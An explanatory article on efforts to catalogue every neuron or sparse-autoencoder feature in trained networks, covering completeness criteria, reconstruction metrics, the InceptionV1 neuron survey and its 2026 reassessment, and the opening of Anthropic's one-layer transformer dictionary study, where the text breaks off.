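# Attempts to catalogue every neuron or feature in real trained networks

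## What a feature catalogue is and what would make it complete

A feature catalogue is a list meant to include every working part of some region of a trained neural network, with a description of what each part responds to and what it does. These parts form during training, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network performs well, without any engineer deciding what each weight is for. Researchers have tried to write such lists since about 2019, starting with a hand survey of the first five layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 and later moving to production language models such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

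Cataloguing neurons or features is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a network works internally. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it, describing the components, and checking the descriptions. The first two steps produce a catalogue. The components may be neurons, which are part of the network's architecture, or features, which researchers have to extract with a second, smaller network. "Unit" here means either one, and each catalogue entry consists of a unit and its description.

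### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, takes the vector as input and adds something to it. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, one layer performs two additions:

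$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The attention heads $h$ bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") processes each position separately, and the neurons are inside it. In the simplest version, neuron $i$ computes one number, its activation:

$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i + c$$

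ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron fires only when the input points far enough along $w_i$. When it fires, it adds its activation times a fixed vector $v_i$ to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe neurons in current models the same way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. A good description of a neuron therefore covers both when it fires and what it adds. In a convolutional image network like InceptionV1, "neuron" means one channel, a small detector that the network applies at every location in the image.

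Even counting neurons requires deciding what counts as one unit. Many recent models use gated MLP layers, where a neuron's activation is the product of two terms and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) treat each such neuron as two units, one per sign, because different input directions produce the positive and negative activations, which push the residual stream in opposite directions.

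The residual stream has no neurons, at least in the sense used in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which reserves the word for axes that the architecture makes special. ReLU, for example, makes axes special by acting on each number separately. Word embeddings, the vectors that start off the residual stream, have no special axes. If a random invertible linear map is applied to them and undone in the weights that follow, the model computes exactly what it did before, from different coordinates. Much the same holds further along the stream, so a catalogue of it has to use units other than the axes.

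### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

If each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, a reader could work out a network's algorithm by describing its neurons one by one. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this hope and lists polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, among the obstacles. The best-known example is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a polysemantic neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

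The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen by training tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When most features were absent most of the time, it stored more than two, though they interfered with each other.

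Representing five features in two dimensions works only if the features rarely occur together. Suppose the features are arrows from the centre of a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is on at strength 1, the reading along its own arrow is 1, the readings along its two neighbours are 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the readings along the far two are −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative numbers to zero, as a bias and a ReLU do, leaves only the right feature active. But if two features that are not neighbours are both on at strength 1, then after the same steps both of their readings are zero, and the feature between them is wrongly active.

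This demonstrates the possibility in toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far it generalises. A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on feature A, the model can predict the correct token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training to lower the loss will therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

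In October 2026, Cammarata challenged the hypothesis directly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the classic evidence from image models, and that most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they stand. A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that neurons are not polysemantic, since a neuron could still fire for unrelated reasons on different occasions. But the choice between neurons and features is open again, after much of the field had treated it for several years as settled in favour of features.

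### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The standard tool for extracting features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation vector $x$ from some point in the model, turns it into a much longer list of numbers that are nearly all zero, and rebuilds $x$ from that list. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write the basic version like this:

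$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1 \qquad \text{(loss)}$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by $\lambda$, a number the researcher picks, and it pushes training toward explanations with few active features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ must have length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

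A feature is one slot in the long list. It consists of a row of the encoder and a column of the decoder, each of which is a direction. The feature fires when the activation points far enough in the encoder direction, and the farther it points that way, the more of the decoder direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. A neuron also has a condition for firing and an effect when it fires, but a feature's directions can point anywhere, and there can be far more features than neurons. The full set of features is called the dictionary.

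Recovering thousands of feature strengths from a vector of a few hundred numbers has no unique answer in general, and only the requirement that nearly all the strengths be zero makes it tractable. A penalty weighted by $\lambda$ pushes the strengths towards zero, but it also shrinks those that should be nonzero. For one feature whose true strength is 1, with $\lambda = 1$, training minimises $(1-f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = 0.5$, half the right value. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest activations.

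A catalogue of features is hard to call complete because the researcher chooses how many features there are. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons. The number of neurons is fixed, but nobody knows of a corresponding number of features to count up to. A dictionary's nominal size can also mislead, because some features never fire. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports that its largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which roughly 65% were dead, meaning inactive on a sample of ten million tokens.

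Researchers also don't agree on whether features are things the model has or just a convenient way to describe it. Bricken and colleagues took no position. Sharkey and colleagues note that there is still no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and that many authors now call a dictionary element a "latent" to avoid prejudging the question.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. Where an SAE rebuilds the vector it receives, a transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

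$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1$$

Here $z(x)$ holds the feature activations and $\text{TC}(x)$ is the prediction. An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, while a transcoder approximates a step of the computation. Dunefsky and colleagues built theirs because, with transcoders in place of the MLP layers, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on weights, so it describes the connection for every input. Some transcoders also predict contributions to later layers. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes these "cross-layer" transcoders from the per-layer kind described above.

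### Five senses of "complete"

People who call a catalogue complete, or incomplete, may mean any of the following:

- Every unit has an entry.
- Each entry predicts when its unit fires and what the unit does.
- Every concept the model represents has a unit.
- The listed units together reproduce the model's activations and behaviour.
- A second attempt yields the same list.

An invented example shows how they differ. A layer with four neurons represents exactly four facts about the current token: whether it belongs to French text, to a date, to a recipe, or to a citation of a court case. The facts occur independently, on 10%, 5%, 2% and 0.001% of tokens. Each adds an arrow of length 1 to the activation. The four arrows are at right angles to one another, but none lines up with a single neuron.

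Suppose a dictionary has four slots. Three learn features for French, dates and recipes, all accurately described, and the fourth is dead. Every live unit has a good entry, but court citations have no unit, so the catalogue is missing one concept in four. Measured by reproduction, it is still nearly complete. A yes-or-no fact with frequency $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so French, dates, recipes and court citations contribute 0.09, 0.0475, 0.0196 and 0.00001. Court citations account for about 0.006% of the total variance, and the dictionary captures the other 99.99%.

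A second training run produces features for dates, French recipes, French text other than recipes, and recipes in other languages. This dictionary rebuilds the activations exactly as well as the first and has a lower sparsity penalty. On a French recipe, the first dictionary has two features on at strength 1, for a penalty of 2, while the second has a single diagonal feature on at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Larger dictionaries often show something similar, called feature splitting, where several narrow features replace one broad one. Sharkey and colleagues cite feature splitting as one reason to doubt that sparser means more interpretable.

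A catalogue of the four neurons has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It reproduces the layer perfectly, because the layer consists of those neurons, and anyone who repeats the count gets the same four. But the arrows don't line up with the neurons' axes, so each neuron responds to a blend of features, and an entry labelling one "French text" would be wrong much of the time.

Real catalogues are harder to judge on nearly every count, including the accuracy of their descriptions. A description can be too narrow, missing cases where the unit fires, or too broad, including cases where it doesn't. Common scoring methods catch the first error better than the second. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "all instances of *stop*" gets a high score from an automated method that depends mostly on recall, the share of real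 firings that the description covers. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. A description can also be roughly right about when a unit fires but omit what the unit does to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap show a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description, which is based on what makes it fire, does not mention John.

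The test for missing concepts is fundamentally limited because nobody has a full list of the concepts a network represents. Researchers can only write their own list and look for matching units. Gao and colleagues did this with 61 classification tasks and acknowledged that the approach relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A concept may also be missing because of the text used to train the dictionary, rather than the dictionary's size. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have one.

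How well a catalogue reproduces a network can be measured, but a perfect score would not be enough to make the catalogue complete. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature at a time could reconstruct every activation exactly by giving each its own feature, but it would only be a copy of the data, with no structure in it. A method can also be better at reproducing activations but worse at reproducing behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders reconstruct an MLP layer's output better than a pruned set of its neurons does, but that the neurons, after a small trained correction, stay closer to the model's predictions.

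To repeat a feature catalogue, researchers can make a new dictionary for the same model or one for a second model trained from a different random start. Bricken and colleagues compared different models and took the matches they found as a sign that features have some existence beyond one network. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared runs on the same model and found that features closely matching single neurons recur, while the others vary more. The list of neurons in a model is fixed, but their descriptions may still vary. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

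### Measuring how much a dictionary reproduces

The usual score for activations is variance explained. With $x_j$ for the $j$-th number in the activation vector, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{Variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \text{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \text{Var}(x_j)}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, one that always outputs the average activation scores 0%, and anything worse scores below zero. Many papers report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained, which *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) computes from the mean squared error. This method agrees with the variance formula above when the errors average out to zero. If a reconstruction is off by the same amount every time, that error is included in the mean squared error but has no effect on the variance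 formula.

Variance explained weighs every direction by how much it varies, whether or not the rest of the model makes any use of it. Loss recovered is an attempt to measure what matters for the output. The loss here is cross-entropy: the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes three runs over the same text, one with the model intact, one with the dictionary's reconstruction in place of the true activations, and one with the activations set to zero. Then

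$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A dictionary that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. The zero baseline is too weak because setting the residual stream to zero removes nearly everything the model has computed so far. The resulting loss is so high that almost any dictionary looks good by comparison.

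Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 60,000 tokens has a loss of 3.0, and zeroing the residual stream at some layer raises the loss to 11.0, the same as guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. Replacing the residual stream with a dictionary's reconstruction of it gives a loss of 3.2, so the loss recovered is (11.0 − 3.2) / (11.0 − 3.0), or 97.5%. But the increase of 0.2 over the original loss means that the probability of the correct next token has fallen by about 18% (as a geometric average), which is a large drop in performance for a language model. A much worse dictionary, with a loss of 4.0, would reduce that probability by 63% and still score 87.5%.

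If the dictionary instead replaces one MLP layer whose deletion raises the loss only to 3.4, the same rise of 0.2 gives (3.4 − 3.2) / (3.4 − 3.0), or 50%. The percentage differs even though the damage is the same, so percentages from different places in a model, or from different models, are not comparable unless the loss after deletion is reported with them.

Bricken and colleagues also had a reservation about using fractions of loss. They expected a long tail of rare features, so each additional percentage point would take more features than the last. Gao and colleagues suggest an absolute measure, the amount of compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model with the dictionary inserted. Their 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2% against the zero baseline, but inserting it raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

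## The hand survey of InceptionV1's first five layers

InceptionV1 is a 2014 network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. About a hundred of those categories are kinds of dog. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a survey of the network's first five layers, grouping 1,056 neurons by what they detect. The survey grew out of Olah's effort to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network.

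The early layers were the easiest place to begin. They have relatively few neurons, and each neuron is only a few steps from the pixels, so a researcher can trace its inputs back to the image.

### Sorting the neurons into families

Neurons in image models often come in families. For example, a dozen neurons might all detect the same pattern at different angles or in different colours. This makes cataloguing neurons much faster, because someone who understands one member of a family mostly understands the rest.

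| Layer | Neurons | Main families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters and colour contrast (together 85%) |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Complex Gabors, colour contrast, low-frequency patterns |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about 25%), tiny curves, corners, textures, colour contrast |
| mixed3a | 256 | High-low frequency detectors (15 neurons, 6%), early curves, small circles and eyes, triangles, black-and-white detectors, beginnings of fur |
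| mixed3b | 480 | Object boundaries, curves (10 neurons, 2%), circles, spirals, fur, eyes, crude heads, colour against a surrounding colour |

A Gabor filter responds to an edge at a particular angle and position, with a particular side dark. A complex Gabor takes input from several Gabor filters, including pairs with dark and light swapped, so it responds whichever side is dark and tolerates small shifts in position. Colour contrast neurons respond to one colour next to its near opposite, such as blue next to yellow.

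The newsletter Dynamically Typed gives the 85% figure for the first layer and reports more than a dozen complex categories by the fifth. The fourth and fifth layers hold 736 of the 1,056 neurons (70%), so most of the survey's entries are in the layers where greater variety makes sorting hardest.

### The evidence for an entry

Olah's team relied mainly on three kinds of evidence. A feature visualization is an artificial image made by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels so that one neuron fires more. Dataset examples are real photographs that make the neuron fire. The third kind is the weights that connect the neuron to the layers before and after it.

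Photographs and visualizations complement each other. Photographs show what a neuron responds to in practice, but they usually contain several things that occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one the neuron detects. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) gives the example of a neuron in a later layer whose top photographs all show dogs' heads. It might detect heads, or only snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. The visualization contains a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which suggests heads. Everything in the visualization is there because it made the neuron fire more, so its link to the neuron's firing is causal. But a visualization shows only what makes a neuron fire most strongly, and the neuron could respond to something quite different at moderate strength.

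To read the weights, it helps to write out what a convolutional neuron computes. At image position $p$, neuron $i$ has activation

$$a_i(p) = \text{ReLU}\Big(b_i + \sum_j \sum_{\delta} W_{ij}(\delta)\, a_j(p+\delta)\Big)$$

where $j$ runs over the neurons of the previous layer and $\delta$ over a small window of nearby positions, for example 5 by 5. The connection between two neurons is thus a small grid of numbers. A positive number means that neuron $j$, firing at that spot, excites neuron $i$, and a negative one means that it inhibits it. (In mixed3a and mixed3b, many neurons receive their input through a narrow intermediate step. Olah's team multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring a ReLU in between, so these grids are approximations.)

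The black-and-white detectors of mixed3a are about the simplest case. Nearly all their large weights are negative and come from neurons that detect colours. In an invented example, the bias is 1 and every colour neuron has weight −2. On a grey patch the colour neurons are inactive, so the detector's activation is 1. If any colour neuron reaches 0.5, the detector's activation falls to zero, and more colour has no further effect. The neuron computes, roughly, "not (red or blue or green ...)". The network may use this to recognise greyscale photographs, which are more common in some ImageNet categories than others.

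Position matters more for the small circle detectors in the same layer, which combine early curve detectors with a cruder circle detector from conv2d2. An arc that opens to the right, for example, belongs on the left side of a circle. A neuron with positive weights for each arc in its proper place fires most when the arcs form a ring.

A neuron's forward weights can correct a name suggested by other evidence. Some mixed3a neurons look like triangle detectors, and lines do feed into them in the right arrangement, but later neurons often seem to use them only to detect several edges at once, or as one of many cues for a convex boundary.

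At the time, automatic labelling was a poor substitute for inspecting neurons by hand. Network Dissection, an earlier method, matches each neuron with the best-correlated concept from a fixed list. One mixed3b neuron, for example, correlates best with cats but, on inspection, appears to detect whiskers pointing left.

### How thorough the entries are

Olah's team devoted separate articles to some neurons and a few minutes each to many others. They suspected that some of the neuron families are real groupings in the network, but described many others as categories of convenience or ones they had little confidence in.

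Mixed3b was the most frustrating layer to catalogue. Many of its neurons detect something more complex than lines and textures but aren't yet specific to any object. Some seem to be early steps toward detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things, and the team found these hard to describe at all. So although the survey covers every neuron in five layers, many are only loosely described or grouped as leftovers.

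Olah put the coverage of early vision at about 80%, and said the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". If 80% coverage means they understood about 845 of the 1,056 early vision neurons, then they understood about 2,150 of the roughly 9,000 deeper neurons, or about one in four. These figures rest on the team's judgement of their own understanding, and for most neurons nobody checked whether the description predicts when the neuron fires.

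### Curve detectors

The team checked ten neurons in mixed3b at length. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, four of them based on how the neurons respond to images.

Visualizations reliably produced curves, even when the program's objective explicitly favored different kinds of image. Photographs that made a neuron fire strongly contained curves at the expected angle, and those that made it fire moderately contained flatter or slightly rotated ones. As the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the next in the family started. They also drew artificial curves so that they could vary the radius and angle independently, which photographs don't allow. Some of these plain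 drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. One weakness was that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

The hardest question was what the neurons do when they fire weakly. Nick Cammarata hand-labelled more than 800 image patches for one neuron, drawn from every level of activation, without seeing the activations. Nearly all the patches that activated it strongly showed curves. But strong activations are very rare. The neuron fires about 11% of the time, mostly weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the patches that activated it weakly.

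Whether this counts against the description depends on how much weight weak firings get. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 1 on 90 patches without curves and at strength 10 on 10 patches with them. Curves cause 10% of its firings but 100 of its 190 units of total activation, or 53%. In the real neuron, curves and imperfect curves likewise accounted for 55% of the output when weighted by activation. The team thought the rest was mostly noise and labelling mistakes. When they visualized which inputs had excited the neuron, they found faint curves in many of the patches labelled as having none. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after the fact, and it has to account for a large part of the output of one of the best-studied neurons in the network.

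The remaining three arguments concern the weights. Early curve detectors in mixed3a excite the mixed3b neuron of the same orientation at every point along its arc, where their smaller curves would be tangent to the larger one. Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it at the same points. This pattern rotates with the preferred orientation, so the ten neurons are nearly rotated copies of one design. Downstream, the neurons that rely most on curve detectors detect plainly curved shapes, such as circles, spirals and rounded three-dimensional surfaces.

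The last argument was a reconstruction. Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, following the team's account of the algorithm (edges make lines, lines make small curves, small curves make larger ones) instead of copying the trained weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared these artificial neurons with the trained ones on drawn curves and found that they responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. The artificial network has around 50,000 parameters, so this is a demanding test of the description, and few entries in any later catalogue have been tested this rigorously. But the artificial neurons were less robust to colour and texture, and the trained neurons have many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand.

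They also did not rule out a second function, but they concluded that if anything other than curves makes these neurons fire, it must be uncommon or have a weak effect.

The team expected the curve family to take a week but spent months on it. At that pace, a small team would need decades to study all 1,056 neurons as closely, although families that resemble one another would presumably go faster. The researchers defended the short entries by pointing out that they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that the months of work mostly added detail. This is encouraging, but curve detectors are about the most favourable case, since people already expected a vision system to have them.

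### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) covers a family of fifteen mixed3a neurons that nobody on the team had predicted, which makes the family a better test of whether the method finds only what researchers are already looking for. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth texture on the other. In photographs they often fire where a sharp object meets a blurred background, such as at the lattice of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But they also fire on a music player where brushed metal meets a shiny screen, so a description like "object in front of a background" would be too narrow.

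The researchers tested the neurons with artificial patterns, varying the angle and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responds most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the family covers the full circle. The strongest input weights to every neuron in the family come from the same two groups of earlier neurons, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse textures. The fine-texture neurons excite each detector on one side of its receptive field and inhibit it on the other, and the coarse-texture neurons do the opposite.

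The detectors mostly help find the edges of objects. Of the 20 mixed3b neurons with the strongest connections to the family, eight detect boundaries of some sort, and those eight tend to respond regardless of which side has the fine detail. Similar families exist in three other image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50), all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. For other families, the survey did not settle how far its categories would apply to other models.

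In 2020 some neuroscientists suggested to Olah's team that high-low frequency detectors might exist in animals. AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026) describes similar neurons in the visual cortex of mice, which have a two-part response and are sensitive to differences in texture or spatial frequency. The resemblance is suggestive, but showing that the two kinds of neuron do the same thing would require a direct comparison.

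### What the neuron list left out

Even a perfect description of every neuron would miss any feature that the network spreads over several of them. The curve family was an early sign of this. Its neurons cover nearly the full circle of orientations, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. The 2020 researchers attributed the gaps partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles and help to fill them.

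Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same five layers. The autoencoders had two to eight times as many features as input neurons and were trained on about 5 billion activations. Gorton then tested the features on drawn curves, as in the original study. Some matched the known curve neurons closely. Others responded to curves at orientations for which no curve neuron exists, filling several of the gaps.

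One double curve neuron contributed mainly to three features: a curve in one direction, a curve in the other, and a leftover feature that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the leftover feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the leftover feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew. This is consistent with Gorton's suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the penalty itself influences which of several possible sets of features an autoencoder learns.

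Gorton also found features behind neurons that the survey had described too loosely or not at all. Olah's team could not categorise neuron 44 in conv2d1, which the dictionary separates into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor features. Neuron 376 in mixed3b, a boundary detector that prefers fur on one side, separates into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

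Gorton thought these selected examples were representative but did not try to show it systematically, so there is no count of how many features are missing from the neuron list. The dictionaries were also incomplete. InceptionV1 splits its later layers into parallel branches with different window sizes. To save computing power, Gorton had trained on only one branch of mixed3a and one of mixed3b, expecting each feature to stay within a single branch. Later dictionaries for all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across branches, and that even the most concentrated feature has only about 80% of its positive weight on the branch Gorton had used.

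### The deeper layers

The survey stopped at mixed3b partly because neurons in later layers were harder to interpret. One of them is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e (4e:55), a polysemantic neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that it was not detecting "some subtle shared feature", because the visualizations showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

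Neurons like this also make the neurons they connect to harder to catalogue. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher can't consider separately. The circuit evidence that worked well for curves is therefore weaker in the layers where visualizations are also harder to interpret.

In a second example, a neuron in mixed4c detects cars by looking for windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car signal appeared to spread across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network seemed to mix the car signal after already isolating it, Olah and colleagues proposed that it was saving neurons by superposition, relying on cars and dogs rarely appearing together.

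By the last layer, the researchers could easily interpret almost no neurons. Researchers studied some deeper neurons carefully, including a set that detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately before combining them. But nobody extended the complete survey past the fifth layer.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, has since trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers in between, mixed4a to mixed4e, to test whether the network's parallel branches specialise. Each autoencoder has 16 times as many features as the layer has neurons, with 32 features active at a time. In the branch with 5-by-5 windows, Bozoukov found complex geometric shapes in mixed4a, animals in particular poses or positions in mixed4b and mixed4c, and particular species in mixed4d and mixed4e. Colour features in mixed4d lie largely in a branch that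 processes one position at a time.

Bozoukov also traced one path through these layers, from features for animals facing left and right, to a feature for animal faces, to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. This shows that the kind of analysis the original team did by hand can work on parts of the middle layers. But Bozoukov offers examples of a trend and explicitly not a full taxonomy, so the work doesn't continue the original survey.

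### A different explanation for the illegible layers

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, gives two ordinary reasons why the deep layers of InceptionV1 were hard to read. The architecture made it difficult for those layers to learn well, and the weak tools for looking at them made them seem messier than they were.

The first of these has some support from the original survey. Olah's team had noticed that even the edge and colour detectors in the first layer were untidier than in other models. They guessed that the training signal was not reaching the early layers properly, since InceptionV1 predates some now-standard methods for training deep networks.

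Cammarata's main evidence is a modernised InceptionV1. He added architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn, but kept the model size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of neurons in the new network's last layer are easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

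Cammarata also reinterprets both of the famous examples, according to the Chinese news article *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026). The new visualizations constrain the program to stay close to the way real images activate the network. Without this constraint, it tends to drift towards the cats and dogs that fill ImageNet, adding whiskers and fur that have little to do with what the neuron detects. Cammarata's group also looked at what suppresses each neuron most. They concluded that neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a flame and the spray from a fireboat all excite it, while round things suppress it.

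This contradicts the 2020 reading, and the fireboat supports it, since a fireboat looks like neither a cat nor a car. But "V shape" could easily be too broad a description. Images contain many V shapes, and a good entry would have to predict which of them make the neuron fire, and explain the furry legs as well. Drawn V shapes of different angles and sizes, without fur or metal, would test this description the way drawn arcs tested the curve detectors.

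According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical things that face the camera, including the fronts of cars. The signal then passes to separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that no later part of the network uses the combination of neurons that was supposed to represent cars. He says this was the only such circuit he and Olah found, and he knows of no other published example. If he is right, the original case for superposition in InceptionV1 was weaker than its influence suggests.

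In another experiment, the group cut mixed3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch to see what happens when space is short. 高 reports that all ten neurons were clear but broader, with a single neuron for curves and rings replacing the ten curve detectors. Superposition would predict ten jumbled neurons, so this is evidence against the idea that networks always pack unrelated features together when space is short. The test may have been fairly gentle, though. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, packing helped only when features were rare, and the edges, colours and curves of early vision are much more common than the specific objects that deeper layers represent.

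The 99–100% figure is the share of neurons judged "easily interpretable", meaning that they look clear through the improved tools, and Cammarata presents the whole essay as an informal working hypothesis. A neuron can look clear even if its description predicts its firing poorly, particularly at the weak activations that caused so much trouble with curves. The figure also comes from a newly trained network. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, although he found that the least legible neurons had expanded step by step to cover related features. The old network's deep layers therefore remain uncatalogued, and the 1,056 existing entries don't automatically apply to the new network.

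*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes doubts from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay amounted to little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata himself said that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. Gorton's missing curve detectors give a concrete reason to ask whether they do, because the gaps between the ten curve neurons in mixed3b showed up when those neurons were already clear. However, 高 reports that Cammarata found that features from sparse autoencoders respond several times more broadly than the original neurons, the opposite of what Gorton's examples suggest. Running both methods on every unit of the same layer, and scoring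 the descriptions on images that nobody used to write them, would do much to settle which is right.

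## Reading a whole dictionary of a one-layer transformer

The survey of InceptionV1 listed neurons, and it stopped before the layers where many of them seemed to mix unrelated things. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried listing features instead, in about the smallest language model that still has an MLP layer. They trained sparse autoencoders on this one-layer transformer, chose one dictionary of 4,096 features for close study, and put every feature in it online, with the text that activates it and the tokens it makes more likely.

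The team described the one-layer model as "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand", but it has practical advantages. It probably has fewer features than a larger model, and training it for a long time takes little compute. Its MLP layer also feeds almost directly into the output, so researchers can calculate which next tokens a feature promotes without following its effects through later layers.

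### The model and its dictionaries

The transformer has 512 MLP neurons. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. They then ran it on 40 million passages, recorded the MLP layer's activations at 250 tokens in each, and trained each autoencoder on about 8 billion of these activation vectors.

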